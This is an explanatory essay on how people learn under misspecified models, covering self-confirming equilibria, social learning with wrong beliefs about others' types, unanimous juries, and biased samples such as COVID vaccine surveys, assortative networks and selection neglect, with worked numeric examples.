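People who know that their models are only approximations can try to be cautious. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who fear that none of their hypotheses is correct and choose actions that would not turn out too badly if that were true. In Formenti's model, more informative feedback always reduces the number of stable outcomes, but greater caution has an unpredictable effect on it. Battigalli and colleagues, by contrast, proved that aversion to ambiguity can only add stable outcomes.

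Statisticians therefore check whether a model is wrong. In a *posterior predictive check*, they fit the model to the data, use it to simulate many new datasets, and see whether the real data look like the simulated ones. In the coin example, Bayes's rule made the learner certain that a fair coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. If the learner simulated 1,000 tosses many times, about 95% of the simulations would have between 570 and 630 heads. The real coin gave 500, so something is wrong with the model.

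This check works without a rival model, but someone has to choose what to compare. The manager estimated the team's ability from average output, so the fitted model will reproduce average output even if the model is wrong. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the manager's belief also passes a more demanding check, because in the long run the differences between actual and expected output vary from week to week just as the manager thinks they should.

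Checking the records from the early weeks would expose the error. The manager now believes that their own ability is 12 and the team's is 10. If that were true, output in those weeks, when the team had a freedom of 20, would have averaged 14. It actually averaged 30. But those weeks are a tiny share of a long history, and a manager who is sure that the team was never any good has little reason to look them up. The mismatch also wouldn't reveal which part of the model is wrong. The manager could decide that the team has become lazier since then, and go on believing in their own ability.

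The usual next step is to enlarge the model. Armstrong (2025) reviews statistical work on misspecification and notes that much of it involves expanding a wrong model until one can defend the new version as correct. For the coin, allowing every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is enough. The manager would have to allow for different values of their own ability.

The larger model contains the truth, but the manager cannot identify it from recent data. At a freedom of 10, a manager of ability 12 with a team of ability 10 would produce 22, and so would a manager of ability 10 with a team of ability 20. To tell these cases apart, the manager has to collect new data by giving the team more freedom. At a freedom of 15, output would be 18 if the manager's old belief were true, but it would actually be 26. A manager who still thinks the old belief is probably right expects the trial to reduce output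 by 4 units a week and may decide, like the gambler, that it is not worth trying.

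## Wrong beliefs about the mix of types

The overconfident manager was wrong about one number, their own ability, and so drew wrong conclusions about the team. People who learn by watching or listening to others depend on similar numbers, the shares of different types among those others. Suppose that 76% of a blender's online reviews recommend it, and that some of the reviewers are fakes who recommend everything. Then

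share of recommendations = fake share + (1 − fake share) × share of genuine buyers who like it

A shopper who thinks all the reviewers are genuine will conclude that 76% of buyers like the blender. One who thinks a fifth are fake will conclude that 70% do, and one who thinks two fifths are fake will conclude that 60% do. After a million more reviews, all three would know the share of positive reviews almost exactly, but they would still disagree about the share of buyers who like the blender.

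Bohren and Hauser (2018), in *Social Learning with Model Misspecification*, give the example of a student who overestimates how many classmates enjoy heavy drinking despite the risk of failing their courses. Suppose 20% of students drink heavily and 30% of those fail a course, compared with 5% of the others, so that 10% of all students fail. A student who knows the 10% and the 5%, but thinks 60% of students drink heavily, will calculate that only about 13% of heavy drinkers fail, because they mistake the good results of careful people for those of drinkers. A cautious person who thinks nearly everyone else is cautious makes the opposite mistake: they see more failures than they expected from so few risk-takers, and decide the risk is even worse than they thought.

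### Learning the mix from what people do

In Harsanyi's basic model, players know the true shares of types from the start. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine 2002; final version in *Games and Economic Behavior*, 2004) examines what happens if players have to learn them. In each round, players' types are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Players know their own types and payoffs, choose their actions, and then observe something about the round. As in any self-confirming equilibrium, their beliefs must fit what they observe. Here they have beliefs about both how common each type is and what each type does, and an error in one can hide an error in the other.

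Players who see everyone's type after each round will learn the share of each type. If they see nothing, any belief about the shares can last. The usual case is in between, where players see what others do but not their types.

Each week a farmer brings either apples or pears to market, whichever crop did better. Each crop does better half the time. Carla and Dan run stalls and must plan before the farmer arrives. Each can earn a sure 0.75 a week. Or Carla can prepare for apples, earning 1 if the farmer brings them and nothing otherwise, and Dan can prepare for pears on the same terms. Both know that the farmer brings the better crop, but Carla thinks apples do better nine weeks in ten, and Dan thinks pears do. So Carla prepares for apples and Dan for pears. Each expects to earn 0.9 a week on average but earns 0.5.

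This is a Nash equilibrium without a common prior. The players are right about one another's strategies but disagree about the distribution of types, which here means how often each crop does better. Several economic models of politics use such equilibria, but Dekel and colleagues argue that they are hard to justify as the result of learning. If Carla and Dan had learned the farmer's strategy by watching the market, they would also have seen that the farmer brings apples half the time, and both would have switched to the sure 0.75. If they never watched, their disagreement can last, but they have no particular reason to be right about the farmer's strategy. Dekel and colleagues object to assuming that people with different priors know one another's strategies, not to the different priors themselves.

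Carla can watch the market for years and still believe that apples do better nine weeks in ten, as long as she also believes that the farmer brings apples in just five out of nine of those weeks, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. This mistake doesn't reduce her earnings, which depend only on what the farmer brings.

A similar mistake can be very costly when the other person's type matters directly. Suppose that an adviser knows whether each investment will rise or fall, and honestly says "buy" or "sell". Two thirds of the investments rise, so the adviser says "buy" two thirds of the time. A client who will not see any results until retirement might believe that the adviser says "buy" whenever an investment will fall and tosses a coin whenever it will rise. This also predicts "buy" two thirds of the time:

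1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Under this theory, doing the opposite of what the adviser says is right two thirds of the time, so the client does the opposite and is in fact wrong every time. The client knows exactly how many investments rise and how often the adviser recommends buying, and is mistaken only about how the two are related. Seeing the result of one investment would raise doubts about the theory, and seeing several would show that it is wrong.

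It also matters whether people keep the same type for life. Suppose an employee can raise a problem with a manager who always listens. A confident employee gains something from speaking up even if the manager reacts badly, while a timid one gains 2 if the manager listens and loses 1 if not. If everyone is confident on some days and timid on others, they will speak up on their confident days, learn that the manager listens, and then speak up on timid days too. But someone who is always timid may never speak up and so never learn this, even if confident colleagues already know it.

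### Juries and unanimous verdicts

Jurors also have to judge one another's types, usually with much less experience to go on. In 1998 Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead juries to convict innocent people. In their model, each juror forms a private impression of the defendant's guilt, which is right with a probability of, say, 0.7. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. So a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may reason that, if their vote matters at all, the other eleven must all have had the impression of guilt. If the others vote by their impressions, the odds on guilt in that situation are

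(7/3)¹¹ × (3/7) ≈ 4,800 to 1

and the juror should vote to convict. When every juror reasons like this, a vote to convict becomes weaker evidence of guilt. In the resulting equilibrium, jurors with an impression of innocence still vote to convict about 82% of the time.

Lupia, Levine and Zharinova (2010), in *When Should Political Scientists Use the Self-Confirming Equilibrium Concept*, point out that this argument requires all jurors to think in the same way and to expect it of one another. Psychologists have found that jurors turn the evidence into a story, and that many think of only one story and are surprised to hear that others fit. Lupia and colleagues therefore add a type of juror who takes their own impression to be the truth and assumes that everyone else had the same one. These jurors simply vote by their impressions. For a jury of twelve who regard both kinds of wrong verdict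 as equally bad, the model gives the following probabilities:

| Jurors who reason strategically | An innocent defendant is convicted | A guilty defendant is convicted |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| One | 0.000002 | 0.020 |
| None | 0.0000005 | 0.014 |

The danger to innocent defendants almost disappears when only one juror reasons strategically. Lupia and colleagues conclude that this danger depends on what jurors believe about one another as well as on the unanimity rule. But they discuss only wrongful convictions. The last column shows that juries whose members vote by their impressions hardly ever convict anyone. If half of all defendants are guilty, these juries reach the wrong verdict 49% of the time, compared with 34% for the strategic jury.

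The simpler jurors also keep their belief only because, in the model, they observe nothing but their own impression. Suppose such a juror correctly thinks a defendant is guilty and expects everyone to agree. If all the jurors were of this type, the jury would acquit 98% of the time, and the juror would learn from the verdict that somebody had disagreed. Real jurors also talk before they vote. The model therefore suits people who serve once and don't think much about the other jurors better than it suits people who have learned from experience.

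In an experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey with juries of three and six students, some participants voted to convict against their own evidence. But the juries convicted innocent defendants less often than the strategic theory predicts, and six-person juries did so less often than three-person juries. This fits a mixture of types, although it could also mean that people try to reason strategically and make mistakes.

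### How a slight error about tastes can take over

When people repeatedly use one another's choices as evidence, small errors about types can build up. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, model a large population who want to know something like the quality of a new product. Everyone starts with one piece of private evidence. In each round, everyone meets a random person and sees whether that person uses the product, which depends on that person's taste and beliefs about its quality. People do not learn from using the product, perhaps because its effects on health take decades to appear.

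If everyone knows the true distribution of tastes, they all eventually learn the product's quality. But suppose they all share a slightly wrong belief about tastes and never question it. Frick and colleagues prove that, for any quality, an arbitrarily small error of this kind can make almost everyone certain that the product has that quality, whatever its true quality is.

A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. In each round, everyone sees what share of the population uses the product and adopts the belief about quality that best explains it. Quality can be anything from 20 to 80. People think that if a product's quality were known to be x, x% of the population would use it. But they slightly overestimate how many people have keen tastes, so the real figure is 5 points lower. The true quality is 60, and early evidence has led everyone to believe this.

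| Round | Believed quality | Expected users | Actual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 55 | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 50 | 50% | 45% |
| 8 | 25 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 and later | 20 | 20% | 15% |

In the first round, people see fewer users than they expected and conclude that the product is worse than they thought. Some of them stop using it, so the next figure is also lower than expected, and they lower their opinion again. If the true quality had been 80, they would have reached the same final belief four rounds later. With an error of 1 point instead of 5, their belief would still fall to the bottom of the scale, but it would take 40 rounds instead of 8.

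At the bottom, people expect 20% and see 15%, so a careful observer could tell that something was wrong. Other errors leave no such clue. Suppose that people underestimate how much tastes vary, and that when everyone believes the quality is x, the actual percentage of users is

50 + 0.9 × (x − 50)

A belief of 70 then produces 68% users, so the belief moves to 68, then to 66.2, and so on towards 50. A belief of 30 rises towards 50 in the same way. Everyone ends up certain that the quality is 50, and exactly half of the population uses the product, as they expect. If people overestimate how much tastes vary, the 0.9 becomes a number above 1, and beliefs move away from 50 towards one end of the scale.

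In general, a belief between the two ends of the scale can last only if

expected users at that belief = actual users at that belief

The true quality does not appear in this condition. If people are right about tastes, every belief satisfies the condition, and their initial private evidence determines which one they settle on. If they are slightly wrong, perhaps only one or a few beliefs satisfy it. Frick and colleagues show that for a broad class of smooth taste distributions, the number of possible final beliefs is finite. So even when the final belief depends on the true quality, a range of qualities leads to the same belief.

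The same reasoning applies to fake recommendations. If people know how many there are, they can allow for them and still learn the truth. But if they even slightly underestimate the number, they see more recommendations than they expected, whatever they currently believe about the product, and in the long run they become certain that it is as good as possible.

The overconfident manager's error about the team also grew, but in proportion to the overconfidence, so a tenth of the overconfidence would have led to a tenth of the error. The team's real ability affected output every week, which limited how far the manager's belief could drift. In the model of tastes, no new evidence about quality arrives after the start. People learn only from one another's choices, which reflect what others believe. Frick and colleagues call this kind of learning "decoupled" from the truth.

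### When nearly correct beliefs are good enough

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, prove what looks like the opposite result. In their model, the world is in one of two possible states, and people act one after another. Each sees all the earlier choices and has some private evidence. People can be wrong about the mix of types, about how others interpret evidence, or about how to interpret their own. If these beliefs are close enough to correct, everyone who learns from others comes to know the truth with probability 1.

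The proof uses the average change in the log odds on the truth from observing one choice, when people are already nearly certain. Suppose this average is 0.05 when people have correct beliefs about the mix of types. If a small error lowers it to 0.04, the odds on the truth still grow without limit. Only an error large enough to make the average negative would drive people away from the truth.

This works only if the average is clearly above zero. Bohren and Hauser ensure this by assuming that some people ignore everyone else and act only on their own evidence. These people's choices keep providing new information about the world, however certain everyone else becomes. Without them, people who were nearly certain would all act on the same belief, and their choices would provide almost no new information. The average would then be close to zero, and a tiny error could make it negative.

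Larger errors can still do harm, including to people who interpret their own evidence correctly. In one of Bohren and Hauser's examples, a tenth of the population acts only on its own evidence. Some people slant all evidence towards one side, and the rest read it fairly but don't realise that others slant it. If 80% are fair readers, everybody learns the truth however strong the slant is. If only half are, a strong enough slant stops both groups from learning it, because the fair readers take the others' choices at face value. Both groups then either become certain of the wrong state or keep changing their minds forever, depending on how strong the slant is.

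The harm from such an error also depends on how many values the truth could take. Suppose the product's quality can only be 20, 40, 60 or 80, and people again overestimate the number of users by 5 points. If everyone correctly believes the quality is 60, they expect 60% and see 55%. They keep the right belief because the next lower quality would predict 40%, which fits worse. If quality could be any multiple of 5, they would switch to 55 and their estimate would start to fall. Frick and colleagues prove that a small enough error does no harm for any finite set of possible qualities, but the error must be smaller as the set grows. They suggest that an agency might therefore do better to publish vague information about a product's safety than exact information. People would learn less when they understood one another correctly, but a slight misunderstanding would be less likely to mislead them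 completely.

Having only a few possible truths is not always enough, however. Frick and colleagues report that when everyone sees the same public record of choices, even a finite set of possibilities gives no protection unless independent evidence keeps arriving. The two sets of results fit together as follows:

| What people see | Possible truths | New independent evidence | Effect of a small enough error |
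|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of random people they meet | A finite number | Only at the start | They learn the truth |
| Choices of random people they meet | A continuous range | Only at the start | They can all become certain of something false |
| Choices of random people they meet | A continuous range | In every round | They end up close to the truth |
| A public record of all choices | A finite number | None that lasts once people are nearly certain | They can all become certain of something false |
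| A public record of all choices | Two | From people who act only on their own evidence | They learn the truth |

How much independent evidence people need depends on the size of the error. Suppose that in the example with a continuous range of qualities, a share s of the population tests the product and acts on its true quality of 60. The others believe the quality is x and, as before, expect x% of the population to use it. The actual percentage is

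s × 60 + (1 − s) × x − 5

and their belief settles where this equals x, which is at

x = 60 − 5/s

If half of the population tests the product, the others settle on 50. If a quarter does, they settle on 40. If only a tenth does, the formula gives 10, so their belief falls to the bottom of the scale, as it did without any testers. If the error were 1 point, a tenth would be enough to keep the belief at 50. A small enough error therefore does little harm for any share of testers, as in Bohren and Hauser's result, but with any given error, too few testers lead to the collapse that Frick and colleagues describe.

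People who understand the population can sometimes do the testers' job. Frick and colleagues add a group who know both the true distribution of tastes and exactly how many others are wrong about it. This group learns the truth, and its behaviour keeps the others close to the truth if the others' error is small. But if the informed group is even slightly wrong about how many people are mistaken, both groups can become certain of the same falsehood. Since nobody is likely to know that number exactly, independent evidence about the product is a more dependable safeguard.

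### Unlearnable or only slow

In Bohren and Hauser's model, a small error only slows learning, as it did for the trusting car buyer. If each observed choice adds 0.05 to the logarithm of the odds on the truth, it takes about 140 choices on average to go from even odds to 1,000 to 1. At 0.04 it takes about 170. If independent people are so rare that each choice adds only 0.005, it takes about 1,400.

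A population that is certain of a wrong distribution of tastes cannot learn the truth, because observing more choices makes its beliefs less accurate. But the decline in accuracy can take far longer than the nine rounds in the table. In the full model, people remember everything they have seen, so the latest round makes up only about 1/t of their evidence after t rounds. Under the approximation Frick and colleagues use for late rounds, an error of 5 points would lower the belief from 60 to about 39 after 100 rounds, and to 20 after about 4,500. An error of 1 point would lower it only to about 56 after 100 rounds, and reaching 20 would take more than 10¹⁷ rounds.

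Frick and colleagues acknowledge that at any fixed time, a small enough error has little effect. Their theorem is therefore most worrying for moderate errors and for people who observe a great many choices or pay attention mainly to recent ones. It also implies, oddly, that people who misjudge one another's tastes may end up better informed if they stop watching one another after a while.

People can avoid this kind of false certainty by giving some probability to the true mix of types. They still may not learn the truth, because many combinations of quality and tastes predict the same choices. A shopper who is unsure how many reviews are fake will not become certain of something false about the blender, but will not find out how many genuine buyers like it either. Similarly, no amount of further advice will show the adviser's client whether the adviser is honest. Both could learn the truth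 from a different kind of data. The client needs to see how some investments turned out, and the shopper needs to find out who wrote some of the reviews.

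## What a representative sample of types repairs

The shopper could pick a hundred reviews at random and trace their authors. If 40 were fakes and 36 of the other 60 recommended the blender, the shopper would know that about 60% of genuine buyers like it. Tracing the hundred reviewers who are easiest to find would not work as well. If genuine buyers use their own names more often than fake reviewers do, this sample would contain too few fakes, and the shopper would trust the reviews too much.

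The random hundred are a *representative sample of types*, meaning that each type appears in the same proportion as in the population, apart from chance variation. Such a sample can correct a false belief about the mix of types, but only if the learner interprets it properly and is willing to believe what it shows.

### The exact condition

Let w_t be the share of type t in the population, and f_t(x) the probability that someone of that type produces the observation x, such as a "yes" to a question. A person picked at random then produces x with probability

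F(x) = Σ w_t × f_t(x)

where the sum runs over all types. Suppose a learner considers a finite number of histories, each with its own account of the types' shares and behaviour, and observes one independently chosen person after another. The learner's beliefs approach the true history if

- the sample mirrors the population, so that the observations really follow F,
- the learner reads each type's behaviour correctly, and so gives every observation the probability it would really have under each history, and
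- the learner gives the true history a positive prior probability.

The reason is the same as in Berk's theorem: the odds on the truth grow without limit against every rival that predicts different observations.

Even a perfect sample cannot distinguish between rival explanations that predict the same observations, so the shopper has to find out who wrote the reviews as well as count the recommendations.

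If the types appear in different proportions v_t, the observations follow Σ v_t × f_t(x) instead. A learner who still thinks the sample is representative will settle on whichever history best fits this mixture.

### A town with two districts

A town is about to vote on closing its centre to cars. Half of the residents live in the centre, where 90% support the plan, and half live in the outskirts, where 10% do. Support in the whole town is therefore 50%. One resident asks their acquaintances, 80% of whom live in the centre, and finds that support among them is

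0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

The resident assumes that these acquaintances are typical of the town. If the resident starts out thinking that 50% and 74% are equally likely, and the answers match the 74% exactly, asking more people has the following effect:

| People asked | Support found | Margin of error (95%) | Odds on 74% against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | ±12 points | 400 to 1 |
| 100 | 74% | ±9 points | 160,000 to 1 |
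| 200 | 74% | ±6 points | 27 billion to 1 |

The error stays at 24 points while the resident's confidence grows. The margin of error measures only how much the result would vary between samples chosen the same way, so it does not account for bias in how they are chosen.

This resident hears every answer correctly and is willing to believe any level of support, so the failure comes entirely from the sample. The other two parts of the condition are also necessary. Suppose the resident asks a random sample of the whole town, but half of the opponents in the outskirts are too polite to object, so they say "It might work", which the resident counts as support. Apparent support is then 55% in the outskirts and 72.5% in the whole town. A larger random sample would only bring the resident's estimate closer to 72.5%.

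Now suppose the resident asks a random sample and understands every answer, but is certain from the start that at least 60% of the town supports the plan. If 500 people out of 1,000 say yes, the resident concludes that support is 60%, the closest figure they consider possible. The odds against even 61% are about 80 to 1.

The people who misjudged one another's tastes made the same mistake as the resident who misunderstood polite answers. They met others at random but misread the others' choices.

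### Misreading people from a known group

*Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) shows that people can misread individuals even when they know exactly what the groups are like. Participants judged fictitious members of a green group and an orange group. Each member had a number between 1 and 100, averaging 40 in the green group and 60 in the orange. The screen showed how the numbers were distributed in both groups. Participants learned a member's group, then estimated the member's number after seeing that many dots for a split second. They earned money only for accuracy.

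Participants judged members of the orange group too high and members of the green group too low, even after dozens of repetitions. The mistake disappeared when participants judged members of only one group. It also disappeared with experience when they saw the dots before they learned the group. Esponda and colleagues conclude that people look for evidence of whatever distinguishes one group from the other, and so tend to find it. The researchers found no sign of ordinary confirmation bias, in which people would have read the dots as closer to the group's average.

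When two groups are the same size, errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in the overall average. A learner who misreads people in this way could therefore be right about the population average and still exaggerate the difference between the groups. A better sample would not reduce that exaggeration, but hiding each person's group until the learner has judged the evidence would.

### Reweighting

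A resident who knows that half of the town lives in each district does not need new contacts. They can work out support separately in each district and combine the results using the districts' real shares:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

In general, the learner multiplies the result for each type by w_t, its share in the population, and ignores its share in the sample.

Asher and Paul ask whether a popular recipe for reducing bias, splitting the difference between two competing histories, works. It works here only because the districts are equally large. If the outskirts held 80% of the residents, true support would be 26%, but splitting the difference between 90% and 10% would still give 50%.

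Reweighting also becomes unreliable when the learner has met very few people of one type. Suppose that only two of 100 contacts live in the outskirts, and that their answers carry half the weight in the reweighted estimate. The estimate is 45% if both oppose the plan, 70% if one supports it, and 95% if both do.

If the resident has met nobody from the outskirts, they have no figure from there to reweight. Support there could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so support in the whole town could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Another thousand contacts in the centre would not narrow this range. The employer who never hires from school X has the same problem, and neither can solve it by calculation.

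The contacts from each district must also be typical of that district. Suppose the resident's contacts from the outskirts mostly work in the centre and have come to view the plan more favourably, so that 40% of them support it. Reweighting then gives 65%, which is closer to the truth than 74% but still wrong.

### Vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually good test of large samples because researchers could compare survey responses with official vaccination records. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* gives the errors of three American surveys up to May 2021. Delphi-Facebook overestimated the share of vaccinated people by 17 percentage points, and the Census Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. A much smaller online survey by Axios and Ipsos, which used a different design, overestimated it by 5.

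Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. Bradley and colleagues (2021), who compared the three surveys, concluded that a sample this large can turn out to be no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

The calculation behind such an *effective sample size* is short. If a share p of the population is vaccinated, the typical error of a random sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, a random sample with a typical error of e contains at most

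n = 1/(4e²)

people. For an error of 0.17, this is about 9.

India had the same problem on a larger scale. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys there between May and September 2021. The COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey (CTIS) had a median sample of 25,000 and the CVoter survey one of 2,700. The larger survey was off by 37 points on average and the smaller one by 14. The formula gives the following effective sizes:

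| Survey | Overestimate (points) | Random sample with the same typical error (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook, United States | 17 | 9 people |
| Census Household Pulse, United States | 14 | 13 people |
| Axios-Ipsos, United States | 5 | 100 people |
| CTIS, India | 37 | 2 people |
| CVoter, India | 14 | 13 people |

The CTIS estimates were already weighted, so reweighting had not removed most of the error. This was presumably because vaccinated people were more likely to take part than unvaccinated people with the same recorded characteristics.

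Researchers also could not have corrected the estimates by subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors varied in size and direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examines 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59, whose estimates ranged from 11 points too low to 18 points too high. In 29 of them, the difference from the official figure was larger than chance would explain, and 24 of these were too high. But seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low. The median error was 2.6 points in the early surveys and 9.8 points overall.

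Very slight selection is enough to cause errors of this size. The Indian comparison splits a survey's error into three factors, which statisticians write as

error = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The remaining factor, r, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and answering yes.

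Suppose the town has 100,000 residents and the resident asks 100 of them, 74 of whom support the plan. The error is 0.24, the square root is about 31.6, and σ is 0.5, so r is only about 0.015. The correlation is so close to zero because almost nobody in the town, whatever their opinion, is in the sample. A resident who thinks their choice of friends has practically nothing to do with the plan is nearly right about the correlation, but their estimate of the town's support is still off by 24 points.

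### Taking acquaintances for the population

*Dispersed Behavior and Perceptions in Assortative Societies* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2022) studies what happens when people fail to correct for mixing mainly with others like themselves. A society is *assortative* if similar people are more likely to meet, as when rich people have more rich friends than poor people do. In the model, people see accurately what their acquaintances do but treat these acquaintances as a representative sample of society, a mistake called *assortativity neglect*.

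In the main example, people decide how much to invest in education. Richer people invest more, and everyone invests more if they think that others do, partly because they will compete with them for college places and jobs. Suppose that incomes average 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the incomes of people who meet have a correlation of 0.5. Somebody with an income of 70 then has acquaintances who average 60, and somebody with an income of 30 has acquaintances who average 40. Let each person's best investment, on some scale, be

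income + 0.3 × average investment in society + 0.3 × average investment among acquaintances

If both people knew the average investment in society, the richer one would invest 47 units more than the poorer one. With assortativity neglect, the difference is 57. The richer person sees heavy investment around them, concludes that the whole society invests heavily, and invests more to keep up. Their acquaintances see this and draw the same conclusion. The same process leads the poorer person to invest less. Each thinks society behaves more like their own circle than it does, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*.

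Frick and colleagues also ask whether these people would ever see something they could not explain, and prove that they would not. Each person can find an income distribution that accounts for all the investments they observe, on the assumption that their acquaintances are acting sensibly. The distribution is wrong, but it fits. If ρ is the correlation between acquaintances' incomes and b is the sum of the two weights in the investment rule, then

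perceived variance of incomes = true variance × (1 − ρ²)/(1 − bρ)²

When ρ is 0.5 and b is 0.6, people think the standard deviation of incomes is 24.7, when it is 20. If b were 0.1, they would think it was 18.2.

Acquaintances have more similar incomes than strangers do, so a person who generalises from acquaintances will underestimate income inequality. But richer acquaintances invest more partly because their own friends are richer. A person who neglects this attributes the whole difference in investment to income, and so overestimates inequality. The second error outweighs the first when people's choices depend strongly on what others do. This may help to explain why surveys find that some people overestimate income inequality and others underestimate it.

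The false belief survives only if people learn about society solely from their acquaintances. Anyone who looked up the national average would see that something was wrong. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is extreme, and they also analyse milder versions in which some people know the truth or generalise only partly from their own circle. As evidence that people generalise this way, they cite an experiment by Dessí, Gallo and Goyal in which participants projected their own number of network contacts onto everybody else.

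### Learning from projects that went ahead

A sample can also be unrepresentative because earlier decisions determined which results can be observed. Philippe Jehiel's *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (2018) analyses investors who judge a new project by the results of past projects that made a similar impression on them. They see results only for projects that somebody carried out and do not allow for this, a mistake economists call *selection neglect*.

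Suppose that half of all possible projects would succeed, and that each investor forms an independent impression of a project, which is right 70% of the time. Past investors went ahead only when their impression was favourable. A new investor has an unfavourable impression of a project, so the odds on success are 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. To check, the investor looks up past projects that make the same unfavourable impression. Every one of them also made a favourable impression on the person who carried it out, so the odds on success among them are

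(3/7) × (7/3) = 1

Half of such projects in the records succeeded. If a project is worth carrying out when its chance of success is above 40%, the investor goes ahead and loses money on average.

More skilful predecessors make this worse. If their impressions had been right 90% of the time, 79% of the past projects that looked bad to the new investor would have succeeded, because the predecessors would have screened out most of the failures. In a related result, Jehiel proved that the presence of rational investors makes the others more overoptimistic.

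The mistake partly corrects itself, because new investors who go ahead with bad-looking projects add failures to the records. In the example with 70% accuracy, the records settle when about three in ten investors with an unfavourable impression go ahead. Bad-looking projects then seem to succeed exactly 40% of the time, so these investors think they are breaking even, although the next such project still has only a 30% chance of success.

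In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel studied this kind of problem in the laboratory and found selection neglect and overoptimism among people who learned from others' results. Enke (2020) studied the selection that occurs when news sources pass on mainly what agrees with their audience's existing opinion. A substantial share of his participants estimated the whole by averaging the information they saw. Many of them did not think of the missing information at all, so a reminder that something is missing might help them more than further data would.

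Learners may also select their own data, as the people who experimented too little did. This can bias their beliefs even if they don't avoid any option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extends the analysis to learners who take smaller samples of options they think are worse. Those who overrate an option choose it often and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it collect little evidence that could change their minds.

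### Representative of which types?

A sample can match a population in one respect and not in another. Suppose the resident suspects that age affects people's views on cars, and makes sure that their contacts match the town's mix of ages. If age makes no difference and 80% of the contacts in each age group still live in the centre, the resident finds 74% support among the young, the middle-aged and the old, so reweighting by age doesn't change the result. The agreement between the age groups looks like further confirmation, although the same overrepresentation of the centre produced all three figures.

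A learner who checks whether a sample is representative therefore relies on their own beliefs about which types matter, and these may be part of the bias that the sample was supposed to correct. Asher and Paul face the same difficulty. In game theory the analyst usually supplies the relevant types from outside the model, and Asher and Paul think it is very hard to say in general which types to include, because anything might be relevant to a history. They add that statisticians who study biased samples have already begun to interpret the data when they choose the variables in their models.

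The best way to draw the sample is to choose people at random. If every resident has the same chance of being picked, the expected share of each type in the sample equals its share in the population, even for types nobody has thought of. For a type with a share w of the population, the share in a random sample of n people typically differs from w by about √(w(1 − w)/n). In a sample of 1,000, that is 1.6 percentage points for people who live in the centre. If half of the town owns a bicycle, it is the same for bicycle owners, whether or not the researcher ever asks about bicycles.

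A random sample can still miss rare types by chance. If one person in a thousand belongs to some type, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Missing them hardly affects an estimate of average support, but it matters a great deal if the goal is to find out whether a town has any arsonists.

Even when people are invited at random, the replies can be unrepresentative if some groups answer more often than others. Suppose a researcher writes to 500 random residents of each district, and 40% reply in the centre but only 10% in the outskirts. The researcher gets 200 replies from the centre and 50 from the outskirts, and support among these 250 people is again 74%. They are no more representative than the resident's acquaintances.

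A random sample of spokesmen contains honest and dishonest ones in the right proportions, but a listener who counts an interpretation as evidence will still misjudge them. To interpret behaviour correctly, the learner also needs some idea of the types involved. Asher and Paul suggest narrowing these down by the purpose of the conversation. A listener who wants the truth mainly needs to know whether a speaker is committing to an answer or avoiding one, and can ignore most other differences between people. This shortens the list of types, but it is only a conjecture about conversations.

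When a random sample is not available, knowing how the selection worked can take its place. The researcher knows that residents of the centre were four times as likely to reply, and can therefore count each reply from the outskirts four times. In the centre, 180 of the 200 people who replied support the plan, and in the outskirts 5 of the 50 do:

(180 + 4 × 5) / (200 + 4 × 50) = 200/400 = 50%

It is enough for the researcher to know what made people more or less likely to reply, provided that within each district supporters and opponents were equally likely to reply. The researcher does not also need to know that the two districts disagree about cars. Investors who learn from past projects could use the same idea. If they knew that someone had approved each project because of a favourable impression, and how reliable such impressions were, they could calculate the true 30% from the 50% in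 the records.

But this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the answers. Finding 74% support among the replies is just as likely if 50% of the town supports the plan and residents of the centre were four times as likely to reply as it is if 74% of the town supports the plan and everybody was equally likely to reply. A researcher who wrongly thinks that residents of the centre were only twice as likely to reply will arrive at 63%, and no number of further replies will correct the figure. Here the researcher has the list of addresses and can count who didn't reply, but the resident who asks acquaintances has no such list and has to guess how they came to know those people.
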